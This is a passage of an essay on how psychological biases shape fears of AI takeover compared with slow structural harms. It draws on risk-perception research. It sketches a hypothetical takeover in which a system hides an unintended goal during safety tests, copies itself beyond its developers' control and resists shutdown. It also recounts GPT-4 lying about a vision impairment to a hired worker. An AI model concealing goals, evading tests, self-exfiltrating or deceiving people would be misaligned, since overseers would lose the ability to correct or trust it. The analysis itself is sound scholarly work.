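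A third proposal, from *The Risks We Dread*, is that people are most sensitive to threats that could wipe out a typical social circle of about 100 people. Losing the people one depends on would have been ruinous for our ancestors, whereas the deaths of a further 900 strangers would have made little difference. In one experiment, Germans feared a risk that would kill 100 people living in Germany more than one that would kill ten, but they feared one that would kill 1,000 no more than one that would kill 100. The number of deaths made no significant difference when the victims were people living in Egypt or German tourists there.

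That experiment was imprecise, and the increase from ten to 100 was only about twice its margin of statistical error, but other experiments in the same series showed the same levelling off. The levelling off could still be learned, since people might find it hard to imagine more deaths than they have acquaintances. But if dread levels off at around 100 deaths, it is a poor guide to a catastrophe that could kill billions. People would find an AI takeover about as frightening as a plane crash. That is a distortion by the test of insensitivity described at the start, and it may lead people to care too little about takeover as easily as too much.

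### Wisdom or error?

Slovic thinks the public's idea of risk is richer than the experts'. Lay people sometimes get the facts wrong, but when they object to a nuclear plant more strongly than its expected death toll seems to justify, it may be because nobody asked them, or because they bear the danger while others profit. These are legitimate concerns that a death count doesn't measure. Even the fear of disaster may involve a factual belief. When Slovic and colleagues compared perceived risk with people's estimates of yearly deaths, the potential for disaster seemed to explain most of the mismatch for nuclear power. People thought reactors killed few people in a normal year, but they worried about a year with a disaster.

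The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that much of the difference between public and expert judgments of risk comes from mistakes, and that governments that follow public dread will save fewer lives than they could. People focus on how bad the worst case would be and stop paying attention to how unlikely it is, which he calls *probability neglect*. In one experiment, he asked law students how much they would pay to eliminate a small risk of cancer. A tenfold difference in the probability had less effect on their answers when the question described the disease in gruesome detail.

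Sunstein also doubts that people follow a clear principle when they call a risk involuntary. Airline passengers choose to fly, and many smokers became addicted as teenagers, yet people tend to call the risk of flying involuntary and the risk of smoking voluntary. In Sunstein's view, the questions that usually matter are how much people know about a risk and how hard it is for them to avoid, which can be answered without relying on intuition.

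Dread can influence how large sums of money are spent. *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’* cites American spending on homeland security, which rose sharply after 2001 even though spending on education and healthcare might have done more good. Gigerenzer points out in *Fear Of Dread Risks* that lightning kills more Americans than terrorism in a typical year.

The psychometric data can't settle this dispute, because dread risk combines the things that Slovic and Sunstein want to tell apart. A high score may come from a considered objection to an unfairly imposed risk or from fear, and usually the two go together. It would help to know which concerns survive reflection. People who still object to an imposed risk after learning that the same money would save ten times as many lives elsewhere are probably expressing a value, while those who change their minds were probably reacting out of fear.

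Sunstein's approach is also harder to apply to AI than to arsenic or air travel. Governments would have to compare the lives that each precaution would save, which requires a probability, and there are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate one. Slovic's approach, which considers fairness and consent, can show that it would be wrong to impose a risk of takeover on people, but it can't show how large the risk is.

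### Which dreadful qualities make a takeover worse?

Some of the qualities in the dread cluster affect how bad a takeover would be, but they are not reasons to think it more likely. The number of victims matters, and a permanent loss of control would also harm everyone born afterwards. Fatality matters too, but it is an incomplete measure because a takeover could leave people alive and powerless. Consent matters because a few companies and governments would have exposed everyone else to the danger.

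The survey question about control asks whether a person can protect herself by skill or care, as a motorcyclist partly can. Nobody could avoid an AI takeover that way. This is a good reason to want collective protection, and it makes the risk harder to accept, but it doesn't make the outcome worse. A lack of scientific knowledge should make people less confident in both high and low estimates of the risk. Gut-level dread is a feeling people have rather than a property of AI, though living in fear is unpleasant, which also matters.

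Structural harm has more of these qualities than one might expect. People under piecemeal state surveillance, for example, did not consent to it and can do little about it individually. If dread were mostly a concern for consent and fairness, people should dread a slow slide into tyranny nearly as much as a machine takeover. The most obvious remaining difference is that a takeover would be sudden.

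Suddenness matters somewhat, because a sudden loss takes effect sooner and leaves less time to respond. To test whether people give it too much weight, a researcher could describe two futures in which humans permanently lose control of their governments, one over a weekend and the other over 40 years. The researcher would tell participants that nobody manages to reverse either change, that the final conditions are identical, and that both futures are equally likely and equally preventable. Participants would have a reason to consider the weekend loss somewhat worse, since it takes away up to 40 years of partial freedom. If they considered it far more important to prevent, only those lost years could justify the difference.

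## Availability: judging likelihood by what comes to mind

Dread seems to affect how bad a danger looks more than how likely it looks. When people judge likelihood without statistics, they often go by how easily they can think of examples. Nobody can remember an AI takeover, but almost anyone can picture one because films have shown it many times. This habit could therefore make a takeover seem less likely than it is if people rely on memory, or more likely if they rely on imagination.

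### Remembering examples and imagining stories

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. For example, someone might estimate the divorce rate in her town by thinking of divorced friends. This method usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads people when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

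In their best-known experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 participants chose first place for most of the letters. Words that start with K are much easier to list than words with K in third place. Paying people for accuracy did not improve their judgments.

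Imagination can mislead in the same way. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many committees of a given size a group of ten could form. There are 45 possible committees of two and 45 of eight, since each choice of two members leaves out the other eight. Yet people's estimates fell as the committees got larger, probably because small committees are easier to picture.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge the likelihood of one-off events by imagining stories that lead to them. An event seems likely if one of these stories is compelling, and nearly impossible if no reasonable story comes to mind. They thought, for example, that a film in which an accident starts a nuclear war would make such a war seem more likely to viewers. They offered this as something many readers would have noticed in themselves, not as an experimental result.

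They also suspected that people imagine only simple stories, in which few things change at once. If so, this would make agentic takeover seem more likely relative to diffuse structural harm, because one machine with one plan is much easier to imagine than dozens of firms, ministries and courts reacting to one another for 30 years.

But another of their conjectures suggests that people may underestimate the likelihood of takeover. A chess player's own plans come to mind more readily than her opponent's, so she may credit the opponent with too little initiative. Someone thinking about a hostile AI system may likewise find it easy to imagine shutting it down and hard to imagine what the system would do to prevent that.

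### What people think kills them

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested how well people judge the frequency of 41 causes of death. In one experiment, 39 students learned that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, then estimated the deaths from the other causes.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
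| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 3,009 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The students generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also gave very different estimates for causes that were about equally common. Tornadoes killed slightly fewer people than lightning, but the students thought tornadoes killed more than five times as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed these differences partly to availability, because the relatively overestimated causes tended to be dramatic and the underestimated ones were mostly undramatic causes such as diabetes and asthma.

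They also read the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, for 184 days spread over a year. Suicide was more common than homicide, but the newspaper reported homicide almost ten times as often and gave it 15 times as much space. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer.

Barbara Combs and Slovic followed this up by counting the deaths reported in two newspapers. According to Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, people's errors correlated strongly with the newspapers' selective reporting, at 0.85 and 0.89. *Charting Death*, an online analysis, quotes Combs and Slovic's finding that there were about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases together. By Lichtenstein and colleagues' figures, disease killed about 90 times as many people as homicide. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading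 Causes of Death*, describe a newer study in which homicide and terrorism still received more coverage than chronic disease, the cause of 70 per cent of American deaths.

These correlations do not show that newspapers cause the errors. Editors may choose deaths that readers already find gripping, and a gripping death would be easy to remember however someone heard about it.

### Newspapers or acquaintances?

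Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, complained that researchers had mostly used availability to explain errors after the fact. To test the idea, Hertwig and colleagues turned it into two precise rules for judging which causes of death are more common. Under the first, a person compares how many people she knows who have died of each cause. Under the second, she compares how familiar each cause sounds. They measured familiarity by counting phrases in a huge archive of German newspapers, where "died from breast cancer", for example, appeared 3,302 times.

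They compared these rules with two others. In one, people keep a fairly accurate mental tally of how common each danger is, but their estimates drift towards the average. In the other, people know only the averages for broad categories, such as diseases and accidents. They then asked German students which of two dangers was more common, and used each rule to predict what percentage would choose each answer.

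Across 736 pairs of dangers, the predictions based on acquaintances and on the mental tally were typically off by about 20 percentage points. Those based on newspapers were off by about 27 points, and those based on categories by about 29. Newspaper mentions predicted judgments well only when students compared one cancer with another.

In 199 of the pairs, most students chose the less common danger, and the acquaintance rule predicted this mistake in 162 of them. But it also predicted mistakes in 74 pairs that most students got right. Hertwig and colleagues think people probably switch between several rules.

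*How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012) compared how well availability and dread predict people's judgments of risks. Recall of affected acquaintances was again the best predictor overall, and examples from the media played a negligible role. Dread mattered more when people judged how risky something was, or how much public money the government should spend to save someone from it, than when they judged how often it happened.

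So the media may influence people's beliefs about familiar dangers less than one would expect from the newspaper counts. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people who cannot recall any cases among their acquaintances may fall back on how familiar a danger feels. If they are right, news and films could affect beliefs about AI takeover, which has no known victims, much more than beliefs about cancer, which most people have seen in someone they know. Some structural harms are easier to recall from life. People may overestimate how often translators lose work to AI if it has happened to a friend, and underestimate it if it hasn't.

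Hertwig and colleagues also questioned the finding that people overestimate rare dangers. Random error alone produces some of this pattern, since any wrong estimate for a cause that kills nobody must be too high. When they started from people's estimates instead of the true death rates, the pattern reversed, and people tended to underestimate the causes they thought were rare and overestimate the ones they thought were common.

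People's tendency to exaggerate small risks would show that they exaggerate the risk of AI takeover only if that risk is small, which is what an argument against worrying about AI is supposed to establish. For takeover, we have only people's estimates and no true rate to compare them with, and in the analysis that started from estimates, the low ones tended to be too low.

### Floods larger than any remembered

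In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates described people on flood plains as "prisoners of their experience", in a passage that Tversky and Kahneman quote. The floods they had recently lived through seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth preparing for. Yudkowsky adds that dams and levees can make matters worse. They prevent small floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions. The remaining floods then do so much more damage that the average yearly damage rises. Yudkowsky thinks people may similarly underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

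The same could happen with AI. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives customers bad advice and engineers fix it within a day. After a dozen such incidents, the bank's managers may conclude that AI failures are small and easy to repair. That is a reasonable conclusion about the chatbot, but the incidents are weak evidence about a much more capable system that might resist repair. Similarly, the absence of any past AI takeover is evidence mainly about past systems, most of which could not have attempted one.

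Personal experience is a poor guide even to rare events that do occur. If a disaster has a one per cent chance of striking a town each year, the chance that it never strikes in 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent, so most people who live in such towns for 50 years will never see it.

Psychologists have studied this problem with gambles. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* compares the choices people make after reading the odds with those they make after trying the options themselves. People who read the odds tend to choose as though rare outcomes were more likely than stated. People who learn from experience tend to choose as though rare outcomes were less likely than they are, partly because they try each option only a few times and may never see the rare outcome.

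A programmer who has used AI tools every day for years without serious harm is learning about the risk from experience, while someone who reads that an expert gives takeover a five per cent chance is learning from a description. If the results for gambles carry over, the programmer may give the risk too little weight and the reader may give it too much. They would differ in how they act, but not necessarily in what they believe. In some experiments, people who gave a rare event too little weight in their choices still overestimated its probability when asked for a number.

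### A convincing story in five steps

Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing but never more probable. Yudkowsky recounts an experiment in which 88 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. When asked to rank statements about her by probability, 89 per cent placed "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so these rankings were incoherent in the way described at the start. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. The students were probably judging by how well each statement fitted Linda's description. That shortcut is different from availability, but both can make a story seem more likely.

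Experts make the same mistake. At a forecasting congress, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, perhaps because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

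Suppose a story about AI takeover has five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance that the story gets this far |
|---|---|
| A company trains a system that plans better than its own staff | 70% |
| The system acquires a goal that nobody intended | 49% |
| It hides this goal during safety tests | 34% |
| It copies itself to computers outside the company's control | 24% |
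| It becomes too powerful for anyone to shut down | 17% |

The final figure is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.17. Yet each step makes the story more coherent. The hidden goal explains why the company did not stop the system, and the copies explain why switching off the original would not help. A reader might well find the whole story more convincing than its first line, although the first line has a probability of 70 per cent and the whole story only 17. Writing down a probability for each step, a remedy discussed later, at least makes this drop visible.

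However, 17 per cent is the probability of this particular story, not of takeover. The company might discover the hidden goal and release the system anyway because a rival was about to overtake it. If there were three independent stories, each with the same probability, the chance that at least one came true would be

1 − (1 − 0.168)³ ≈ 0.42.

Real stories about takeover share some of their steps, so they are not independent and the total would be lower. But it could still be well above 17 per cent. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. If seven independent events each have a ten per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 52 per cent.

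Reassuring stories can mislead in the same way as frightening ones. Suppose someone argues that AI will be safe because developers will test it thoroughly, governments will enforce the rules, rivals will cooperate, monitors will catch any misbehaviour, and engineers will be able to shut a bad system down. If safety requires all five and each has a 90 per cent chance given the others, the chance of safety is only 59 per cent. If any one would be enough, the argument is much stronger, but the list sounds equally comforting in both cases.

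People also tend to give an outcome a higher probability when someone lists the ways it could happen, which psychologists call the *unpacking effect*. Suppose one group estimates the chance that humans lose control of AI this century, and another gives separate estimates for losing control to an escaped system, to an automated army, through a gradual handover of infrastructure, or in some other way. If the categories do not overlap, the second group's estimates should add up to the first group's estimate. If they add up to more, the list may have reminded people of real possibilities, or it may have made far-fetched ones seem important. Listing the ways a takeover attempt could fail might also lower the estimate artificially.

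So the same person may give too high a probability to a detailed story about a scheming machine and too low a probability to the broad possibility that AI systems take control in some way.

### Skynet and other stories

The detailed story most people know is that of Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) argues that Skynet's charisma leads people to worry too much about hostile superintelligence. The paper compares this to conservation, where people care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat.

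Agar and Vilaça distinguish between worrying more because of new evidence and worrying more for other reasons. A scientific report showing that the climate is changing faster than expected gives people new evidence, while a well-made film with appealing actors may frighten them more without providing any. This distinction is close to the test of changing something irrelevant to the risk. They think ChatGPT's abilities justified somewhat more worry about superintelligence, but that stories like Skynet's account for part of the increase.

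They do not test this, and they decline to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without that estimate, they can show that films are a bad reason to worry, but not that people worry too much. They accept that a film about climate change could bring public worry closer to the right level even if the film offers no evidence, and the same could be true of a film about AI.

They also rely on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a finite pool of worry, so fear of Skynet leaves less concern for climate change. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment is some evidence against a strict trade-off, at least within AI, because stories about existential risk did not reduce concern about AI's present harms.

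Fiction might also make takeover seem less likely by making it seem silly. Someone who pictures takeover as a war against metal skeletons may dismiss a warning about software that gets around its engineers because it reminds her of *The Terminator*. Zador and LeCun titled their article against the fear of takeover *Don't Fear the Terminator*. The film's plot is improbable because it requires time travel, but that does not make other kinds of takeover less likely. Fiction could alarm some viewers and make others scoff, in which case the audience's average estimate might not change.

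For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in 2020, from fields including computing, literature and ethics. The scholars complained that most stories present AI either as a threat or as a solution to everything, which distracts the public from what the technology can do. They wanted more stories about everyday uses of AI, though such stories attract less attention and advertising revenue. Chubb and colleagues say that they studied what specialists believe about these stories, not the stories themselves. They also did not measure what audiences believe, so the interviews are weak evidence that films have changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

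News about real AI systems can turn into something like fiction as people retell it. Quanta Magazine traces a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television. In his version, the language model GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle designed to keep out bots, so it went online, hired a human to solve it, and lied about having a vision impairment. In fact, researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and dealt with the worker on its behalf. They also reminded it of its task when it lost track.

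Leaving the researchers out turns the episode into a simple story about a machine with a plan, the kind that Tversky and Kahneman expected to come to mind most easily. People who heard only Harari's version now have a memorable example of a machine outwitting a human, which probably makes takeover seem more likely to them than the full account would. But GPT-4 made up the lie about the vision impairment itself, so anyone who dismisses the whole episode as hype is ignoring a small piece of real evidence.

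## Why slow harm without a culprit raises less alarm

Harari's version of the GPT-4 story is easy to retell because a machine tricks a man. The piecemeal spread of face recognition is harder to make into a story because it has no villain. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert has an evolutionary explanation for why slow harms without a culprit leave people calm. He was writing about climate change, but if he is right, people will tend to fear an AI takeover more than a slow loss of influence over their own institutions, even if the slow loss is more likely.

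### Gilbert's four features

In an essay in Random House's *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), Gilbert asks why Americans worried more about terrorism than about global warming. He answers that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, which terrorism has and global warming lacks. In a later talk of the same title, he calls such threats "intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous".

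Our ancestors' survival depended on working out what other people were planning, so we pay close attention to anything somebody does on purpose. Gilbert points out that people worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody, than about influenza, which kills at least a quarter of a million people a year. Immoral acts cause anger or disgust, which drive people to respond. Gilbert says every society has moral rules about food and sex, but none has one about atmospheric chemistry. Animals have been dodging immediate dangers for hundreds of millions of years, while the ability to anticipate distant ones is only a few million years old. People also notice fast changes much better than slow ones. Los Angeles drivers grumbled as traffic worsened over decades, but Gilbert thinks the same change in a single day would have caused an uproar.

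Comparing terrorism with global warming is a poor test of the theory, because the two differ in many other ways. Terrorists adapt to defences and may strike again, which is a good reason to spend money on stopping them, and giving up fossil fuels is expensive. *Climate Change Is Morally Repugnant*, a blogger's reply to Gilbert, objects that many people do worry about the climate. A theory about the human brain in general has to explain them as well as the people who don't. Experiments that vary one feature at a time are more informative, and the best of them concern intention.

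### The same harm, done on purpose

The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested whether people judge a harm to be larger when someone intended it. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, participants read about a chief executive whose poor investment cut his employees' pay. Some learned that he had invested badly on purpose, to make the employees work harder for future profits, while others believed he had made a mistake. The financial loss was the same, but the first group thought the cut did more damage to the employees and their families.

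That might not be an error, since people may well suffer more when their boss has cheated them. This explanation fits the next experiments less well. Participants read about a town with a severe water shortage, watched a series of losses appear on a screen, such as $600 of ruined crops, and estimated the total. Those who thought a drought had caused the shortage came within about $100 of the right answer. Those who thought a man had diverted the water overestimated the total by about $2,200, and paying people for accuracy did not remove the bias. The total does not depend on anyone's motives, so the overestimate is a clear distortion by the irrelevant-cue test.

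The original paper, *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, attributes the exaggeration to a desire to blame. *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (Ames and Fiske, 2015) found more direct signs of that desire. Participants who had read about an intended harm were more likely to choose blaming and punishing over other appealing tasks, and they kept at it longer.

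Legal training does not remove the bias. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and people without legal training all rated intentional harms as more severe than matched accidental ones. Judges and attorneys rated accidental harms as less severe than the other participants did, but rated intentional harms about the same. The gap was therefore wider among judges and attorneys, which suggests that people may learn part of this reaction, even if they inherit some of it.

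People are also more forgiving of harm that is a by-product of some other aim. Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron reported this preference in 2002, and *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* replicated it in Hong Kong and the United States, with an effect about two-thirds as large. Structural harm is nearly always a by-product. A ministry that buys cameras for border checks wants secure borders, and the loss of privacy is a side effect.

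But a harm can upset people even when nobody intended it. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, report four experiments in which people judged the same outcome to be worse when humans caused it than when nature did. One outcome was the number of birds killed by an oil spill, and such spills are seldom deliberate. Every harm from AI is man-made, so this bias should increase concern about surveillance as well as takeover.

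It is also unclear whether people would see an AI system as a culprit. Gilbert mentions experiments in which people resented an unfair deal from a human player but not from a computer, and in which people said an electric shock hurt more when a person gave it than when a machine did. If people react to a hostile AI system as they did to those machines, it will alarm them less than a human enemy would.

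Ames and Fiske measured how bad a harm seemed, not how likely it seemed. An AI takeover is about as bad as anything people can imagine, so believing the machine intended it can hardly make it seem worse. The participants who blamed the drought estimated its damage accurately, so these experiments show people exaggerating intended harm rather than underestimating unintended harm. But unintended harm gets less when the two compete for the same money and attention, as Ames and Fiske think happens when governments spend on preventing terrorism at the expense of reducing malnutrition.

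### Disgust, delay and gradual change

There is less evidence on Gilbert's other features. Immorality overlaps with intention, because people usually condemn deliberate harm more than accidents, but disgust may have an effect of its own. Rottman and Young (2019) varied the amount of wrongdoing, for example by changing "small" to "large". The amount strongly affected how wrong harmful acts seemed, but had considerably less effect on judgments of impure ones. A replication with 783 people in five African countries found a similar pattern.

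Someone disgusted by fake nude pictures may therefore object to one picture almost as strongly as to a thousand. This supports Gilbert's idea that disgust can produce a reaction out of proportion to the damage. It does not show that people ignore threats that don't disgust them. Moral rules can also change, as when many people came to condemn drink-driving, which no ancestral rule covered.

For imminence, Gilbert relies on choices about money. Most people would rather have 200 euros in 13 months than 100 euros in 12 months, but he says they become impatient when they could have the 100 euros today or the 200 in a month. A common model of this reversal is

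present value = amount / (1 + *k* × delay),

where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1.5 per month, 100 euros today beats 200 in a month, which is worth only 80. A year further off, the two sums are worth about 5 and 10 euros, so the larger one wins. People may treat dangers differently from payments, however. Imminence also makes an awkward fit with the rest of the theory when it comes to AI, because surveillance is already here and a takeover is not. If imminence mattered most, people would worry more about the structural harm.

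To demonstrate the effect of suddenness, Gilbert showed his audience a picture in which something changed over 20 seconds. Most people missed the change until he sped it up. This shows a limit of visual attention, but citizens can use records to follow unemployment or the number of cameras in a city. A more serious problem is that a slow trend may never give them an occasion to act. If the share of important decisions made by humans fell by 3 per cent a year, no single year would look like an emergency, but less than a third of the original share would remain after 40 years.

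### One victim or two hundred thousand

Slow harm might also raise less alarm because its victims are numerous and anonymous. *Scope insensitivity* is a failure to respond to the size of a problem. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes a study in which researchers asked people what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Exxon commissioned the work after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, though a member of the research team writes in a later foreword that the company put no pressure on them.

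Economists measure this response by *scope elasticity*, roughly the percentage increase in what people will pay when the problem grows by one per cent. For the birds it is

ln(88 / 80) / ln(200,000 / 2,000) ≈ 0.02.

*Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) reports that some researchers have suggested an elasticity of 0.2 or 0.5 as an adequate response to scope. At 0.2, people who offered $80 for 2,000 birds would have offered about $200 for 200,000, and at 0.5, $800.

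A weak response can be reasonable. Someone with only $80 to spare can't offer $800, and people may value each addition less than the one before. Lopes and Kipperberg list 13 explanations for scope insensitivity, several of which involve no irrationality, and note that many surveys find that people would pay more to solve larger problems. In their own survey, people would pay 1,086 Norwegian kroner to prevent a small Arctic oil spill and 1,869 to prevent a very large one, but the differences in what they would pay for the intermediate sizes were too small to be statistically reliable.

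Scope insensitivity also weakens the response to extinction. With an elasticity of 0.02, a catastrophe that killed eight billion people would seem only about 15 per cent worse than one that killed eight million. That elasticity was estimated for birds, not people, so the figure is only an illustration, but it fits the experiments in which dread levelled off at around 100 deaths. Takeover therefore has no obvious advantage over structural harm in the alarm its scale would raise.

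If people respond to proportions, extinction might raise more alarm, because it would kill everyone, the highest proportion possible. In a 1997 study, people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. But *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original experiments with 4,799 people in all, and found the same preference in two attempts and the opposite in three.

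The *identifiable victim effect* is the tendency to give more help to a particular person than to statistical victims. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people five dollars each for an unrelated survey, then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who saw a picture of a little girl and read about her gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.17. Learning about the effect beforehand narrowed this gap, mainly by reducing the average gift to the girl to $1.36, while gifts to the statistical victims barely changed.

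Later evidence is much less favourable. Lee and Feeley's *The identifiable victim effect* (2016) combined 41 studies and found a correlation of only 0.05, so identifying the victim explained about 0.25% of the variation in helping. The effect seemed reliable mainly in certain cases, such as when the victim was a single photographed child in poverty. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed these studies in 2023 to allow for unpublished studies that found no effect, and the correlation fell to 0.002. They also failed to replicate Small and colleagues' result. In a close replication of another well-known experiment, with 1,835 Americans, neither identifying a sick child nor asking for help for one child instead of eight made a detectable difference.

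*Helping one or helping many?*, a review of 95 samples, suggests that people respond less as the number of victims grows. Still, the identifiable victim effect is too doubtful to explain much about how people react to AI. If visible victims matter, it may be mainly because they can complain, sue and appear in the news.

### Catastrophe without a takeover

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk comes from an abrupt event, typically a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption, which gradually weaken a society. Eventually a shock that a stronger society would have survived, perhaps a large cyberattack, causes an irreversible collapse.

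According to Kasirzadeh, an accumulative catastrophe builds up slowly but can end with a sudden shock, such as a cyberattack. People might notice only that shock and blame whoever launched the attack, overlooking the gradual damage that made the catastrophe possible.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that needs no final shock in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument goes roughly like this:

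1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles.
3. Firms and states that refuse to use it fall behind those that do, so even reluctant ones adopt it.
4. As institutions depend less on people, people lose the power that came from being needed. Strikes matter less, for example, and formal controls such as voting become weaker.
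5. These losses reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich through AI can influence laws and culture, and the new laws and culture favour still more use of AI.
6. In the end, humans have too little influence left to reverse the process.

A state that lives on oil revenue is a partial precedent for the fourth step. It has less reason to listen to its citizens because it does not need their taxes. The argument does not depend on any AI system deceiving anyone or seeking power. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked, and the combined result could still be something hardly anybody wanted.

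The third and sixth steps are the easiest to dispute. Governments sometimes restrain competition, as they do with child labour, and citizens could use AI advisers to spot the trend and organise against it. And if AI systems obeyed their owners, the owners would stay in charge, so the result might be an oligarchy instead of the disempowerment of all humans. Defenders of the argument can answer that owners face the same competition as everyone else, and that people would have to become alarmed early enough to organise before they lose their leverage.

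Gilbert's theory gives a reason to worry that gradual disempowerment will raise too little alarm. The process has no plotter and no obvious day on which to protest, and each step may bring cheaper goods or better medicine. But people might also be calm because they think, perhaps correctly, that it won't happen, so their calm does not show that they are underestimating the danger.

### Structural harms with a face

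Job loss, deepfakes and harm to children seem to contradict Gilbert, because they cause plenty of alarm even though people often call them structural or societal harms. For instance, parents have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of their children.

Part of the answer is that the label "structural" covers too many kinds of harm. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen explain that Zwetsloot and Dafoe contrasted structural risks with misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, and with accidents, in which a fault or oversight makes a system behave harmfully. A boy who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate is misusing AI. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt herself is closer to an accident, and her parents can blame the company that released it. Neither harm is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, although the market that rewards careless products is a structural source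 of risk.

Structural job loss can still have visible victims. A translator whose agency replaces her with software knows what she has lost and can be angry with the people who decided it. A graduate who never gets an interview because of the same trend may have lost just as much, but she can't tell whether to blame AI, a weak economy or her own application.

The table applies Gilbert's features to three kinds of AI harm. The entries are judgments about the scenarios, not survey results.

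| | AI takeover | Fake nudes of a pupil | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Yes, if people credit AI with intentions | Yes | No |
| Immoral | Yes | Yes, and disgusting | Not obviously |
| Imminent | Disputed | Already happening | Early steps perhaps, worst effects later |
| Sudden | In most versions | Yes, for the victim | No |
| Visible victims | None so far | Yes | Few until late |

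If Gilbert is right, we would expect people to neglect gradual disempowerment most, and to worry about fake nudes at least as much as AI takeover, because fake nudes have all four features and are already causing harm. High concern about deepfakes or children in a survey would therefore not refute the theory. To test it, researchers would have to ask separately about harms with no identifiable victim or culprit, such as the slow weakening of voters' influence.

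### Giving structural harm a villain

When a harm has no culprit, people may soon find one. In Morewedge's experiments with gambles, described earlier, participants were most likely to suspect another person's influence when they lost. Agar and Vilaça observe that even a disease can acquire a personality. Siddhartha Mukherjee called his history of cancer *The Emperor of All Maladies* and described the book as a biography. Similarly, someone worried about AI's effect on jobs may end up talking mostly about one greedy billionaire.

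Having a villain to blame could correct some of the neglect that Gilbert describes. He thought Americans would make global warming their top priority if a brutal dictator were behind it. Some harms do have a real culprit, such as an executive who hid evidence that a product was dangerous. But blaming one person for a structural harm can lead to the wrong remedy. If competition is forcing firms to replace their staff, a new chief executive will face the same pressure as the old one.

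The scheming AI system could be a villain of this kind. Someone who senses that people are losing influence over their institutions might find it easier to picture a machine taking that influence than thousands of firms giving it away. Her fear of takeover would then partly be a fear of structural harm, and a survey that treated the two fears as alternatives would misclassify her. This is speculative, but an experiment could test it. Participants would estimate the probability that humans lose control of their governments over 40 years. One group would read that competition between firms caused the loss, another that a scheming AI system did, and a third would read no cause. If the group that read about the scheming AI system gave the highest probability, that would be a conjunction fallacy caused by the presence of a villain.

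## Which AI risks the public worries about most

If evolved intuitions make an AI takeover seem likelier than it is, surveys should find that people rate takeover as more likely than structural harm, and that vivid warnings about takeover make them worry less about other risks. If the intuitions instead fail to respond to a danger that doesn't look like a predator or a human enemy, people should rate takeover as unlikely, and warnings should do little to change that.

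The way people rank AI risks is weaker evidence than it seems about whether their judgments are distorted. Suppose a man's evidence supports a 2 per cent chance of AI takeover and an 80 per cent chance of large job losses, but films have raised his estimate for takeover to 20 per cent. He would overestimate takeover tenfold and still rank it far below job losses. Experiments with warnings are more informative because they compare people who differ only in what they have just read.

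### Headlines about catastrophe

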